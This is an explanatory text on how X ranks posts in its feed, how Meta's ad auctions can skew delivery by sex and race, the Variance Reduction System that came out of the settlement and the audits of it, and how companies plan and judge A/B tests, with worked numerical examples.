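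Antipov reports the following weights from the August release, among others.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it elsewhere | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking as "not interesting" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
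| Reporting the post | −234 |

The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports the post has received. The chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, so the report term takes away, on average, less than half of what the like term adds. Many people instead divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. This mistake became so common that X's developers added a correction to the code the day after the release.

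Even a small predicted chance of a report can change the order of two posts. Say posts A and B both score 0.070 with X's August weights. If the model also predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report for B, the report weight of 234 lowers B's score by 234 × 0.0001, or about 0.023, which puts it below A.

A weight thus reflects both how much X cares about an action and how rare the action is. This makes it hard to infer X's priorities from the list. Muting has almost twice the weight of blocking, but perhaps only because the model gives muting lower probabilities.

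People misunderstand mass reporting in the same way. According to Antipov, X says that a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, and that it counts for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. A group that opens a post from a chat link and reports it should therefore have little effect on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions, however, that coordinated reports could still influence training or moderation, which lie outside the formula.

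### Adjusting the order

If the software sorted posts by this score alone, one author who posts often could fill the screen. X therefore adjusts the scores with rules and numbers that people chose.

A post whose negative terms outweigh its positive ones gets a score in a narrow band just above zero, which ranks it below every post with a better balance. Keeping the score positive also ensures that it falls when several later adjustments multiply it by less than one. Multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would raise it, for example from −1 to −0.75.

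X then reduces the scores of repeated authors. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent and the fourth about 34 per cent. These figures fit a simple formula:

Multiplier for an author's *n*th post = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(*n* − 1)

The multiplier never falls below 0.25, however many posts the author has. A further multiplier of 0.75 applies to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. If post B is the second post from an account the user doesn't follow, its score falls from 0.070 to 0.070 × 0.625 × 0.75, or about 0.033.

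To help new authors, X's August code could lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place in the feed, provided that fewer than 1,000 people had seen it. A model trained on past reactions has little data on such a post. Showing it to a few people provides that data, but takes up a place that could have gone to a safer choice.

The final adjustment for variety considers posts together. X uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical method for choosing a set whose members are both good and different from each other. In the standard form of the method, two posts with qualities *a* and *b* have this joint value, where *s* is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated posts to 1 for identical ones:

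Value of the pair = *a*² × *b*² × (1 − *s*²)

Suppose the best candidate is a tennis clip with a quality of 1. A second tennis clip has a quality of 0.9 and a similarity to the first of 0.8, so the pair scores 0.81 × 0.36, or about 0.29. A recipe has a quality of 0.7 and a similarity to the first clip of 0.2, so that pair scores 0.49 × 0.96, or about 0.47, and the method picks the recipe. X has a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much quality outweighs variety, and in August it was 0.65.

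X has to add this step because its model scores posts one at a time. A company can instead train a model to arrange the whole list. *DeGRe* (2026) describes such a model for Taobao Flash Shopping, part of a Chinese shopping app. The model builds the list item by item, taking into account the value of the complete list. In an eight-day test on 2 per cent of traffic, it brought in 1.0 per cent more orders and 2.99 per cent more sales by value than an older reordering model, but took about 15 milliseconds longer. Because an item's place depends on its neighbours, a company also can't store and reuse scores as easily as X does.

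X adds advertisements last. A separate auction picks the ads, and X's software then places them among the posts. It separates the posts that advertisers would accept beside their ads from those they wouldn't, and groups the acceptable ones around each ad. This can move ordinary posts, so the final order partly reflects what advertisers want to avoid. Suggestions of accounts to follow go in the sixth slot, and a survey, if there is one, goes in the twelfth.

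### From hand-made features to learned ones

Twitter's older ranking models needed engineers to decide which properties of a post might matter and to write and maintain code that computed each one. According to *Reference & Glossary*, an outside guide to that system by ernests, a quick first model used about 20 such features and the main ranking model about 6,000. X says that removing these features has greatly simplified its data systems.

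Phoenix instead learns its own description of each user and post. There are too many users and posts for each to have its own row in a table of embeddings, so the software uses hash functions, which turn an ID number into an arbitrary but repeatable position in a smaller table. Two posts may share a row, so X uses several hash functions for each lookup, which makes it unlikely that two posts will share all their rows. Training then adjusts the numbers in these rows to improve the predictions. If the same people tend to like two posts, the posts will usually end up with similar embeddings, even if nobody has labelled their topics.

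Companies have also been interested in transformers because language models improved so much as they grew, and recommenders might do the same. *Scaling Transformers for Discriminative Recommendation via Generative Pretraining* (2025) describes a partial switch to transformers at AliExpress, an online marketplace. The team kept its existing model, which had hundreds of features and trained on new data every day, but replaced the part that handles a shopper's history with small transformers. The team reports significant gains in a live test.

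Generative recommenders produce the next item much as a language model produces the next word, whereas Phoenix scores posts that another program has found. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) tested one for 15 days on the homepage of 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace. *S-GRec* (2026) tested another on 5 per cent of the advertising traffic in WeChat Channels, Tencent's video service. *LazFormer* (2026) describes a ranking model for the homepage of a large shopping platform that was first trained generatively and has five transformer layers instead of three. All three papers report the effect on gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold.

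| Test | Compared with | Change in sales value | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 homepage | A traditional recommender | +25.3% | |
| 1688 homepage | An existing generative recommender | +3.4% | More views and clicks for rarely shown items |
| WeChat Channels ads | The system in use | +1.19% | Dislike rate down 2.02% |
| Shopping homepage (*LazFormer*) | A transformer with fewer layers | +9.85% | Orders up 3.38%, item page views up 5.21% |

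The 25 per cent figure compares two whole systems that may differ in many ways, and the paper offers it only as a broad reference, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the learned representations. The gain over the existing generative system is a better measure of the new training method, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 6.1 per cent. Companies also have more reason to publish a success than a failure. Sales may be easier to increase than long-term use; the language-model ranker that Li and colleagues tested at Netflix barely changed the company's core metric.

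Larger models are expensive to run, because a feed must appear almost at once. *LazFormer* cut the number of requests each machine could handle by 12.1 per cent, so the platform would need about 14 per cent more machines for the same traffic. Engineers often reduce this expense by training a large model and serving a smaller one. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) reached a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, but the version that went live on a music service had 126 million. It still improved quality more than any earlier neural network there. At 1688, several "teacher" models are used only in training, and a "student" that has learned from them handles all live requests, so responses take about as long as with the existing generative system. *S-GRec* uses a large language model to evaluate recommendations during training, but not while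 the user is waiting.

### What people still decide

X's claim to have removed every hand-made feature and "most heuristics" fairly describes the inputs to its ranking model, but many rules remain outside the model, such as the 75 per cent multiplier for strangers' posts. People no longer build into the model the assumption that recent posts or posts from friends are likely to interest someone, but they still decide what it should predict, how much each prediction counts, which posts are eligible and which records it learns from.

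The list of actions in the formula can change what a feed rewards. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of dwell time, the time a user spends on a post before scrolling on, from the 2023 formula. He argued that rewarding it would promote trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never share. X's 2026 formula includes dwell time, with a weight of 0.004 per second. A like has a weight of 0.5, but the model might give a typical post only a 0.10 chance of a like, which adds 0.05 to the post's score. If the model predicts dwell time in plain seconds, 12.5 seconds of expected viewing would add the same amount. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against treating such sums as an exchange rate, because the actual contribution depends on how X scales its predictions.

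Designers can also change a weight to promote something they want. X gives original posts from mutual followers (users who follow each other) a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. If post B came from a mutual follower, its score would rise from 0.070 to 0.02 + 20 × 0.010 = 0.22. A mutual follower's post that the user is unlikely to answer gains almost nothing. X has thus chosen to encourage conversation between mutual followers, which is a narrower aim than showing them more of each other's posts.

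Some ranking choices are openly commercial. In 2023 Twitter boosted the scores of people who paid for its Blue subscription. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that the boost could double a subscriber's score among people who didn't follow them and quadruple it among those who did. Narayanan cautions that doubling a score may not necessarily double an author's reach, which also depends on what else each user could see and how people's reactions change later predictions.

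The training data may matter more than any of this. Narayanan observes that models with different designs but the same training data generally behave more alike than models with the same design but different data. A recommender finds patterns in users' past behaviour, but staff choose how far back to go, which reactions to count, and whether to include those from outside the feed.

Companies tune these choices by experiment and revise them often, which is why Twitter stored its 2023 weights apart from its code. Mick, a commentator who reads each release with an AI's help, reports in the December 2026 thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" has changed from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and that a like now counts for 0.708. If a reply still counts for 5, it is worth about seven likes, and post A again ranks above post B.

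Because a predicted reply adds so many points to a post's score, authors have a reason to write posts that fish for replies. Mick also describes what looks like a response from X, which now uses AI to label such posts. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies will not count towards these posts' ranking. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because one of the switches that control it isn't in the public code.

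The release often leaves outsiders with this kind of uncertainty. X told Social Media Today that it wants people to be able to find out why they see particular content. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that releasing part of the code will achieve this, because the role of the Grok model remains unclear. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists among the omissions the trained settings of the live Phoenix model, the ad auction, some of the safety rules and the instructions given to the AI that classifies posts. Narayanan noted in 2023 that platforms generally can't release trained models without endangering users' privacy. An outsider can therefore work out how X would combine a set of predictions about a post, but not what those predictions would be for a real user.

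## Turning an advertiser's goal into ad delivery

A platform ranks the posts in a feed by how users are likely to react to them. It chooses ads by likely reactions and by how much advertisers bid, in an auction it runs whenever it has a space to fill. The advertiser decides who is eligible to see an ad, and the platform chooses which of those people do see it. That choice, called ad delivery, can leave out most people of one sex or race even if no one asked for that.

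### What the advertiser decides

Suppose a timber company wants to recruit loggers on Facebook. It supplies a picture, some text and a link to its vacancies, chooses an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina, and sets a budget. It also chooses an objective. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) describes the objectives Facebook offered at the time: as many impressions (showings of the ad) as possible, responses such as clicks, or sales.

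The timber company wants people who can fell trees without getting hurt. Facebook doesn't offer that as an advertising goal, so the company will probably choose clicks. Like the designer of a feed, it has to settle for a proxy, and this one is imperfect because people who can't use a chainsaw can also click on a job ad.

The advertiser usually doesn't decide what to pay for each person either. Advertisers on Meta's platforms generally state a budget and let Meta bid for each user on their behalf, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Meta doesn't tell them what it bid or what any one user cost.

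Advertisers are also losing some control over where their ads appear. *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August Meta warned some advertisers that they would no longer be able to keep their ads out of particular places, such as Facebook's search results, or out of whole apps. Meta's software would instead put each ad wherever it predicted the best response. Meta gave no date for the change. By October it had revised its guidance to let advertisers keep some control, according to *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance* (Hutchinson, 2026).

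### The auction

When a space opens, Meta compares all the ads whose audience includes the person looking at the screen. The ad with the highest total value wins. Imana and colleagues give the formula:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, and the quality score is a judgement of the ad's text and images. Multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated action rate gives the most an impression is likely to be worth to the platform. If an advertiser will pay $2 for a click and the viewer has a 2 per cent chance of clicking, one impression is worth up to 4 cents.

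Suppose Meta bids $2 a click for the timber company, and its model predicts a 0.02 chance of clicking for every man in the audience and a 0.01 chance for every woman. (A real model makes a separate prediction for each person.) The quality score is 0, and the best rival ad always has a total value of 0.03.

The job ad's total value is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 for a man, which beats 0.03, but only 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 for a woman, which doesn't. The ad therefore wins every auction for a man and none for a woman, although the predictions differ only by a factor of two. This could happen even if the predictions were accurate. In an audience of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, 200 of the men and 100 of the women would then click the ad if they saw it. No women would see the ad, even though they would make up a third of the people interested in it.

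The result is this stark because the best rival's value never changes, whereas in practice it varies from one auction to the next. The table shows how often the ad would win if that value were spread evenly over a range.

| Best rival's total value | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.03 | 100% | 0% |
| Anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05 | 75% | 25% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.06 | 67% | 33% |

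Delivery matches the two-to-one difference in predictions only in the last row. When rival values cluster more tightly around 0.03, the auction makes the difference in delivery larger than two to one.

The budget also affects who sees an ad. An ad that won every auction it could might spend a day's money by mid-morning and miss everyone who logs on after work. Platforms therefore pace the budget, spreading it over the period the advertiser has paid for. Ali and colleagues note that platforms document their pacing methods poorly, but two simple methods would have different effects. A platform could skip some auctions at random, which would leave the mix of viewers unchanged. Or it could lower the bid, which can change the mix. With rival values from 0.01 to 0.05, cutting the bid from $2 to $1.50 reduces the share of auctions won to 50 per cent for men and 12.5 per cent for women. Men then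 make up 80 per cent of the viewers instead of 75, even though the advertiser has changed only its budget.

### Separating price from prediction

A lopsided audience doesn't by itself show that the platform's predictions caused it. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran ads promoting careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and found that Facebook consistently showed them to more men than women. Ali and colleagues recount that this happened even though Facebook had more female users and the women who saw the ads were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker suspected that women were more expensive to reach because other advertisers were bidding more for them.

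In the timber company's auction, suppose men and women both have a 0.02 chance of clicking, but the highest competing value is 0.03 for men and 0.05 for women. A $2 bid has a total value of 0.04 and reaches only men, while a $3 bid has a total value of 0.06 and reaches both. A company that could afford only the $2 bid would therefore reach only men, even if the model predicted the same chance of clicking for both sexes.

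Ali and colleagues tested this by running the same ad to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 per cent of the people who saw the ad at the smallest budgets and less than 45 per cent at the largest. The pattern held for an audience of all US users and for one built from random phone numbers. Budget alone can therefore change who sees an ad, in the direction that Lambrecht and Tucker proposed.

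To test whether an ad's content also affects who sees it, the researchers ran pairs of different ads at the same time, with the same budget, objective and audience. Both ads in a pair faced the same competing ads and the same mix of people online, so any difference in who saw them had to come from the ads themselves and how Facebook's software handled them. Neither ad has to reach equal numbers of men and women. If men are cheaper to reach that day, both ads should lean male by the same amount.

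One pair of ads promoted bodybuilding and cosmetics. On average, over 75 per cent of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad were men, and over 90 per cent of those who saw the cosmetics ad were women. The researchers then stripped both ads down to a blank image and a link, and put the parts back one at a time. The headline and text made little difference, but the picture restored nearly all the skew. In another test, they swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

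This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the picture without waiting to see how people responded. To check, Ali and colleagues took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made each one 98 per cent transparent. The image data was still in the file, but the ad showed a white square on the screen. All the ads had the same headline, text and link. Among all US users, the audience was about 58 per cent male for ads with the hidden masculine pictures, against 44 per cent for the hidden feminine ones. These shares were statistically indistinguishable from those for the same pictures in full colour.

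Viewers couldn't see the pictures, so their reactions to them can't explain the difference. An automated system must have extracted information from the image files and used it to steer delivery. The experiment doesn't show how that system works or where it learned to associate particular images with men or women.

### Jobs, houses and colleges

Not every skew is objectionable. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience for the country music list was 80 per cent white, compared with 13 per cent for the hip-hop list. They accept that this could be relevance prediction working as intended. Jobs and housing are different because US law prohibits discrimination in advertising them, and because someone who never sees a vacancy can't apply for it.

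The researchers targeted the same audience with ads for 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures. The people who saw the ads for lumber jobs were 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. Those who saw the supermarket cashier ads were 85 per cent female, and those who saw the taxi ads were 75 per cent Black. These were the most extreme results, and the researchers had not asked for any of these imbalances.

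Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so Ali and colleagues had to infer it from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to upload a list with white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. If the list's only Charlotte voters were Black, for instance, the researchers could count anyone Facebook reported as seeing the ad in Charlotte as Black. About a tenth of the showings were outside the chosen areas and couldn't be used to infer race.

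With this method, a regional difference could look like a racial one, since people in Charlotte might like taxi jobs more than people in Raleigh do. The researchers therefore repeated the test for their housing ads with the areas reversed. Black users made up from 51 to over 72 per cent of the audience, depending on the property. The researchers used only one arrangement for the job ads, so regional differences might explain part of the racial figures for those ads, but not the figures on sex.

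An audit by Imana, Korolova and John Heidemann found that Facebook's delivery of job ads differed by gender even when the jobs required the same qualifications. The audit paired vacancies from employers whose existing staff differed in their balance of men and women. Qualifications could not explain the difference in this audit, but they might have in the earlier job results, because loggers and cashiers need different skills and perhaps Facebook was sending each ad to the people best qualified for the work.

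The same researchers, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), paired for-profit colleges with public ones in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. Black students make up 25 per cent of enrolment at for-profit colleges in the United States and 14 per cent at public ones, and studies have linked the for-profit sector to lower earnings and more loan defaults. The chosen colleges mostly admitted at least half of their applicants and offered degrees online, so neither grades nor distance should have mattered much. The ads used the same headline apart from the college's name, and showed no faces.

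To decide whether a difference could be chance, the researchers divided it by its standard error, a measure of how much such differences vary from sample to sample:

*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the Black shares of the two ads' audiences, *s* is the Black share of both audiences combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people each ad reached. In one test, the Black share was 7 percentage points higher for Strayer University's ad than for Colorado State's. If each ad had reached 1,500 people and half of the combined audience had been Black, the standard error would be about 0.018 and *Z* about 3.8. The researchers counted any *Z* above 1.64 as significant.

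The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. With pictures like those the colleges used in their own ads, which often showed students' faces, the gap between Strayer and Colorado State rose from 7 points to 11 in comparable tests. The researchers also tested ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52 per cent Black, against 44 per cent for Colorado State's.

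The two colleges in a pair still differ in ways that users might care about, such as how familiar the name is or whether a relative went there. The audit establishes that Meta's software delivers the two ads differently by race, but it can't show how much of the difference reflects people's real interests. Imana and colleagues argue that this distinction matters less in law, because under the US doctrine of disparate impact a significant difference in outcome is enough to make the platform justify it. Even if a college targeted Black and white applicants equally, Meta's software could still recreate past enrolment patterns.

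### Writing a rule for the outcome

Public pressure on Facebook first focused on how advertisers chose their audiences. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that housing advertisers could exclude African Americans from seeing their ads. Facebook settled with civil rights groups in 2019, and Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) presents that settlement as the start of the company's later work on delivery. After the settlement, advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer target people by age, gender or postal code. But the lumber ads had used no such targeting, so the restriction could not have fixed their delivery. When the US housing department sued, Facebook replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination, but the experiments by Ali and colleagues provided some.

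The Justice Department filed its own complaint in June 2022, alleging that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by housing law. The two sides settled within a week. According to the department's page on the case, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum the law then allowed. It also gave up a tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads. The department noted that this was the first time a court would oversee how Meta targets and delivers ads.

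The settlement did something rare for a system built from a goal. It added a partial specification of the outcome. Nobody has to say which person should see which housing ad, but the overall audience has to look roughly like the people who were eligible to see it. VRS measures this with two ratios:

Eligible ratio of a group = the group's share of all ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days

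Delivery ratio of a group = the group's share of this ad's impressions

It then adds up the gaps, ignoring their signs, and halves the total:

Variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Variance here means roughly the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the ratios to match, which is different from its usual meaning in statistics. If men have an eligible ratio of 0.45 and women 0.55, but 90 per cent of an ad's impressions go to men, the variance is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. To reduce it to 0.10, men's share of impressions would have to fall to 55 per cent.

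Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surname and postal code. While a housing ad is running, VRS repeatedly measures the ad's variance and applies a multiplier that raises or lowers its bid for particular viewers. The part of VRS that chooses the multiplier uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance measurement to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance. It doesn't receive anyone's sex or race.

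In the timber company's auction, multiplying the bid by 1.6 for women would raise it to $3.20 and the total value to 0.032, just enough to beat 0.03. The ad would then reach both sexes. If it reached equal numbers of men and women, 1,000 impressions would bring the advertiser 15 of the clicks it had asked for instead of 20. VRS could also lower the bids for men until the ad lost some of the auctions to reach them, which would shrink the gap without showing the ad to more women.

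Meta has to bring only a certain share of housing ads within the limit. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court what this share, known as coverage, had to be for each threshold, with targets that rose over the year. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, beside the results Meta reported for the first period.

| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Reported, first period | Target, December 2023 |
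|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, confirmed that Meta had met these first targets. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. In a later review, Guidehouse again calculated coverage itself and found no difference from Meta's figures. But it used aggregated data that Meta had supplied, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic and does not show whether the underlying counts were right. Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about cost.

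### Whether the repair worked

Imana and colleagues ran the missing test in 2025, again with paired ads, but this time the two ads in each pair were identical. They labelled one copy as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and left the other unlabelled. Since Meta can reject an unlabelled housing ad, they used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, two universities and insurance. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget. They targeted the two copies at separate audiences so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other, so the copies may have faced somewhat different competition.

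VRS did what the settlement required. Variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with it fell below 10 per cent in every pair and below 5 per cent in 15 of them. Variance by sex was lower, and was below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 ads even without VRS.

As outsiders, the researchers couldn't see the eligible ratio, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery of the ads that had VRS switched on. They acknowledge that this weakens the figures, because it assumes VRS gets the ratio right on average and almost guarantees that its ads will look close to the target. The results still show that VRS pulls very different ads towards much the same audience, but they can't confirm that it is the correct one.

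The side effects don't depend on that estimate. With VRS on, the $20 ads reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02 per cent more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, which normally goes mostly to Black women, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups.

This is levelling down, which means making outcomes more equal by worsening them for the group that was doing better. The settlement permits it because variance depends only on each group's share of impressions. Suppose the eligible ratios for men and women are equal, and an ad gets 800 impressions among men and 200 among women. Its variance is 0.30. If VRS cuts the men's impressions to 300 and the women's stay at 200, the variance falls to 0.10. The ad then meets the threshold, although its total impressions have halved and women see it no more than before.

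The settlement also counts impressions rather than people. If the eligible ratios for men and women are equal, an ad that a hundred men see once each and one woman sees a hundred times has a variance of zero. Every ad also counts equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues calculated the possible effect using 32,867 political ads, whose size Meta makes public. The target for race allows Meta to leave out 19 per cent of ads. Leaving out a random 19 per cent would exempt 19 per cent of impressions, while leaving out the largest 19 per cent would exempt 78.9 per cent. The researchers don't report that Meta leaves out the largest ads, and housing ads may vary less in size. But the terms don't prevent it, and Guidehouse wasn't asked to check.

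Variance is another proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to the others. The goal was for more people to hear about homes they could live in, but an ad can satisfy the rule even if fewer people hear about them. The lawyers who wrote the settlement faced much the same problem as the engineers who wrote the Lufthansa specification.

Meta describes VRS more favourably, as a system meant to bring an ad's actual audience closer to its eligible one. It says people's interests and activity can affect how ads reach different groups, even without targeting by gender or postal code. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta announced that it had extended VRS to job and credit ads in the United States, which the settlement didn't require, and cited the reviewer's finding that it had met its targets. None of this contradicts the 2025 evaluation of housing ads. No target concerned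 the number of people reached, so Meta could meet them all and still reach fewer people.

The voluntary extension looks weaker. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label with three different audiences. The people it reached were 43 to 44 per cent Black when it was labelled as housing, 55 to 60 per cent when it was labelled as employment or credit, and 60 to 65 per cent when it had no label. One ad is limited evidence about two whole categories, but Meta has published no targets for them that would allow further checks.

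### A simpler alternative

VRS raises costs. To test whether any fair system would, Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget by hand into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In most of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

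Splitting the budget is also easier to understand. Anyone can check that each group received $5, whereas advertisers never see how VRS changed their bids. It doesn't guarantee equal numbers of viewers, though, since some groups cost more to reach. Most advertisers also couldn't do it themselves, because they don't know their audience's race and Meta doesn't let them target by it. Meta would have to split the budget, using the same estimates of race that VRS already uses. Meta has software that divides budgets between campaigns automatically, so Imana and colleagues doubt that the engineering would be difficult. They also suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads.

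They also recommend rule changes for future settlements, which could measure people reached instead of impressions, set separate targets for large and small advertisers, and forbid a fairness system from reducing the total number of impressions. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) turns the findings into guidance for lawyers and enforcement agencies who might negotiate the next settlement.

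The Meta settlement and the court's oversight were due to end on 27 June 2026. The last review listed on the Justice Department's case page dates from late 2024. Some limits on advertisers have continued. In January 2025, Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* replaced the credit category with a broader one for financial products and services. Shortly before the settlement's end date, Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation still included a setting that removes forbidden targeting features from job ads. On 9 July 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded that advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products still had to declare the category and accept restricted targeting. These rules limit what advertisers can choose, the part of the problem that Facebook had begun to address by 2019. It is unclear whether Meta still adjusts the delivery of housing, job and financial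 ads.

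## Testing a change on live users

Engineers use A/B tests to judge a change to a weight in a feed or a bidding rule in an ad auction. Lees and Martin Montull (2025), who work on Meta's ad systems, said in their conference talk *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* that thousands of engineers at Meta run thousands of experiments at once on advertising alone.

### Planning the test

*A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023) reviews 141 studies and divides testing into designing a test, running it and evaluating the result. The design starts with a hypothesis. The team behind the video app might expect, for example, that giving predicted survey ratings more weight in its ranking score will raise the share of users who return the next day from 40.0 to 40.1 per cent.

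Most tests randomly assign whole users rather than individual visits. If each visit were assigned separately, the same person might get the old feed in the morning and the new one at night, and the team couldn't tell which one brought them back. *AgentX* (2026), a paper about AI agents that propose and test changes at the Chinese video app Kuaishou, describes assigning by account for changes tied to an account, and by device for changes to how the app works on a phone.

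Next-day return is the main metric here. The team names this metric before the test so that nobody can later pick whichever number happened to rise. The team also chooses guardrail metrics, such as loading time and advertising revenue, and decides how far each may worsen. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) gives exact rules for screening changes to an ad auction. A new version must keep at least 98 per cent of the old version's impressions every day, because a good total can hide a very bad day. It must also keep 97 per cent of the value to advertisers, which the paper counts as clicks plus ten times conversions (such as sales).

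However, if each launch may lower a guardrail metric by up to 1 per cent, ten launches in a row can lower it by 9.6 per cent without any of them breaking the rule.

### How many users the test needs

Some users would return more than others even if both feeds were identical, so the team needs enough people for these differences to average out. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) derive a common rule in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. For a yes-or-no outcome with a starting rate *p*, and a smallest effect worth detecting *d*, the number of users in each arm (the old version or the new) is:

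*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² = 16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.001² = 3,840,000

The test therefore needs 7.68 million people. The 16 in the rule comes from two requirements. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5 per cent of the time when a change does nothing. The team also wants an 80 per cent chance of reaching that threshold if the effect is real, known as the test's power. This requires the true effect to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, so *d* must equal 2.8 standard errors. The standard error of the difference is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and solving for *n* gives a multiplier of 15.7, rounded up to 16.

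Because the formula squares *d*, detecting half the effect takes four times as many people, or 15.4 million per arm. Teams can reduce the number needed by adjusting for each user's past behaviour. If past behaviour has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the adjustment removes a quarter of the variance, and 2.88 million people per arm are enough to detect the original effect.

In an app with 500 million users, raising the share who return each day by a tenth of a percentage point brings back 500,000 more people a day. Large gains are rare. Kohavi (2022) estimates in lecture slides that perhaps one experiment in 10,000 at Microsoft's search engine Bing raised a key metric by 10 per cent. At Kuaishou, eight changes to the main feed together raised time in the app by 0.561 per cent, an average of about 0.07 per cent each. A company that ignored effects of this size would have few changes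 to launch, and would also miss small losses that add up.

### Running it and deciding

A serious bug could reach millions of people before anyone notices, so teams start with a canary, a release to a small share of users. Lees and Martin Montull describe how Meta's ad experiments move from draft to canary to full run, while software adds one region at a time and checks the system's health. Engineers can also stop an experiment at once with what the talk calls a big red button. A canary catches little besides crashes because it includes too few people to detect small effects. With 38,400 people in each arm, a hundredth of the planned number, the video app's team could reliably detect only changes of about one percentage point or more.

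When the full test ends, the team first counts the users in each arm. If the arms contain 3.83 and 3.85 million people instead of 3.84 million each, the gap is over seven standard deviations from the expected even split, so something has gone wrong with the assignment or the logging. If the counts are fine, the team compares the outcomes. Suppose 40.00 per cent of users in the old arm returned and 40.11 per cent in the new one. The standard error of the difference is about 0.035 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.04 to 0.18 points.

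At Kuaishou, the agents conclude from their analysis that the change should be kept, tested for longer, or discarded. People often make the final decision. At the Chinese games company NetEase, AI agents research, write and train new versions of a recommender (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026, *AutoLR*). Engineers then choose which versions to test on users, and a human Launch Review decides which of those everybody gets.

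After launch, a company may keep perhaps 1 per cent of users on the old version, as a holdback, to see whether the gain lasts (the next section covers how well a short test predicts this). A holdback can also block new experiments. At Kuaishou, 64.7 per cent of the ideas that failed checks before coding did so because a holdback, another experiment or a separate block of traffic already controlled the setting the agents were trying to change.

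### Tuning weights when metrics disagree

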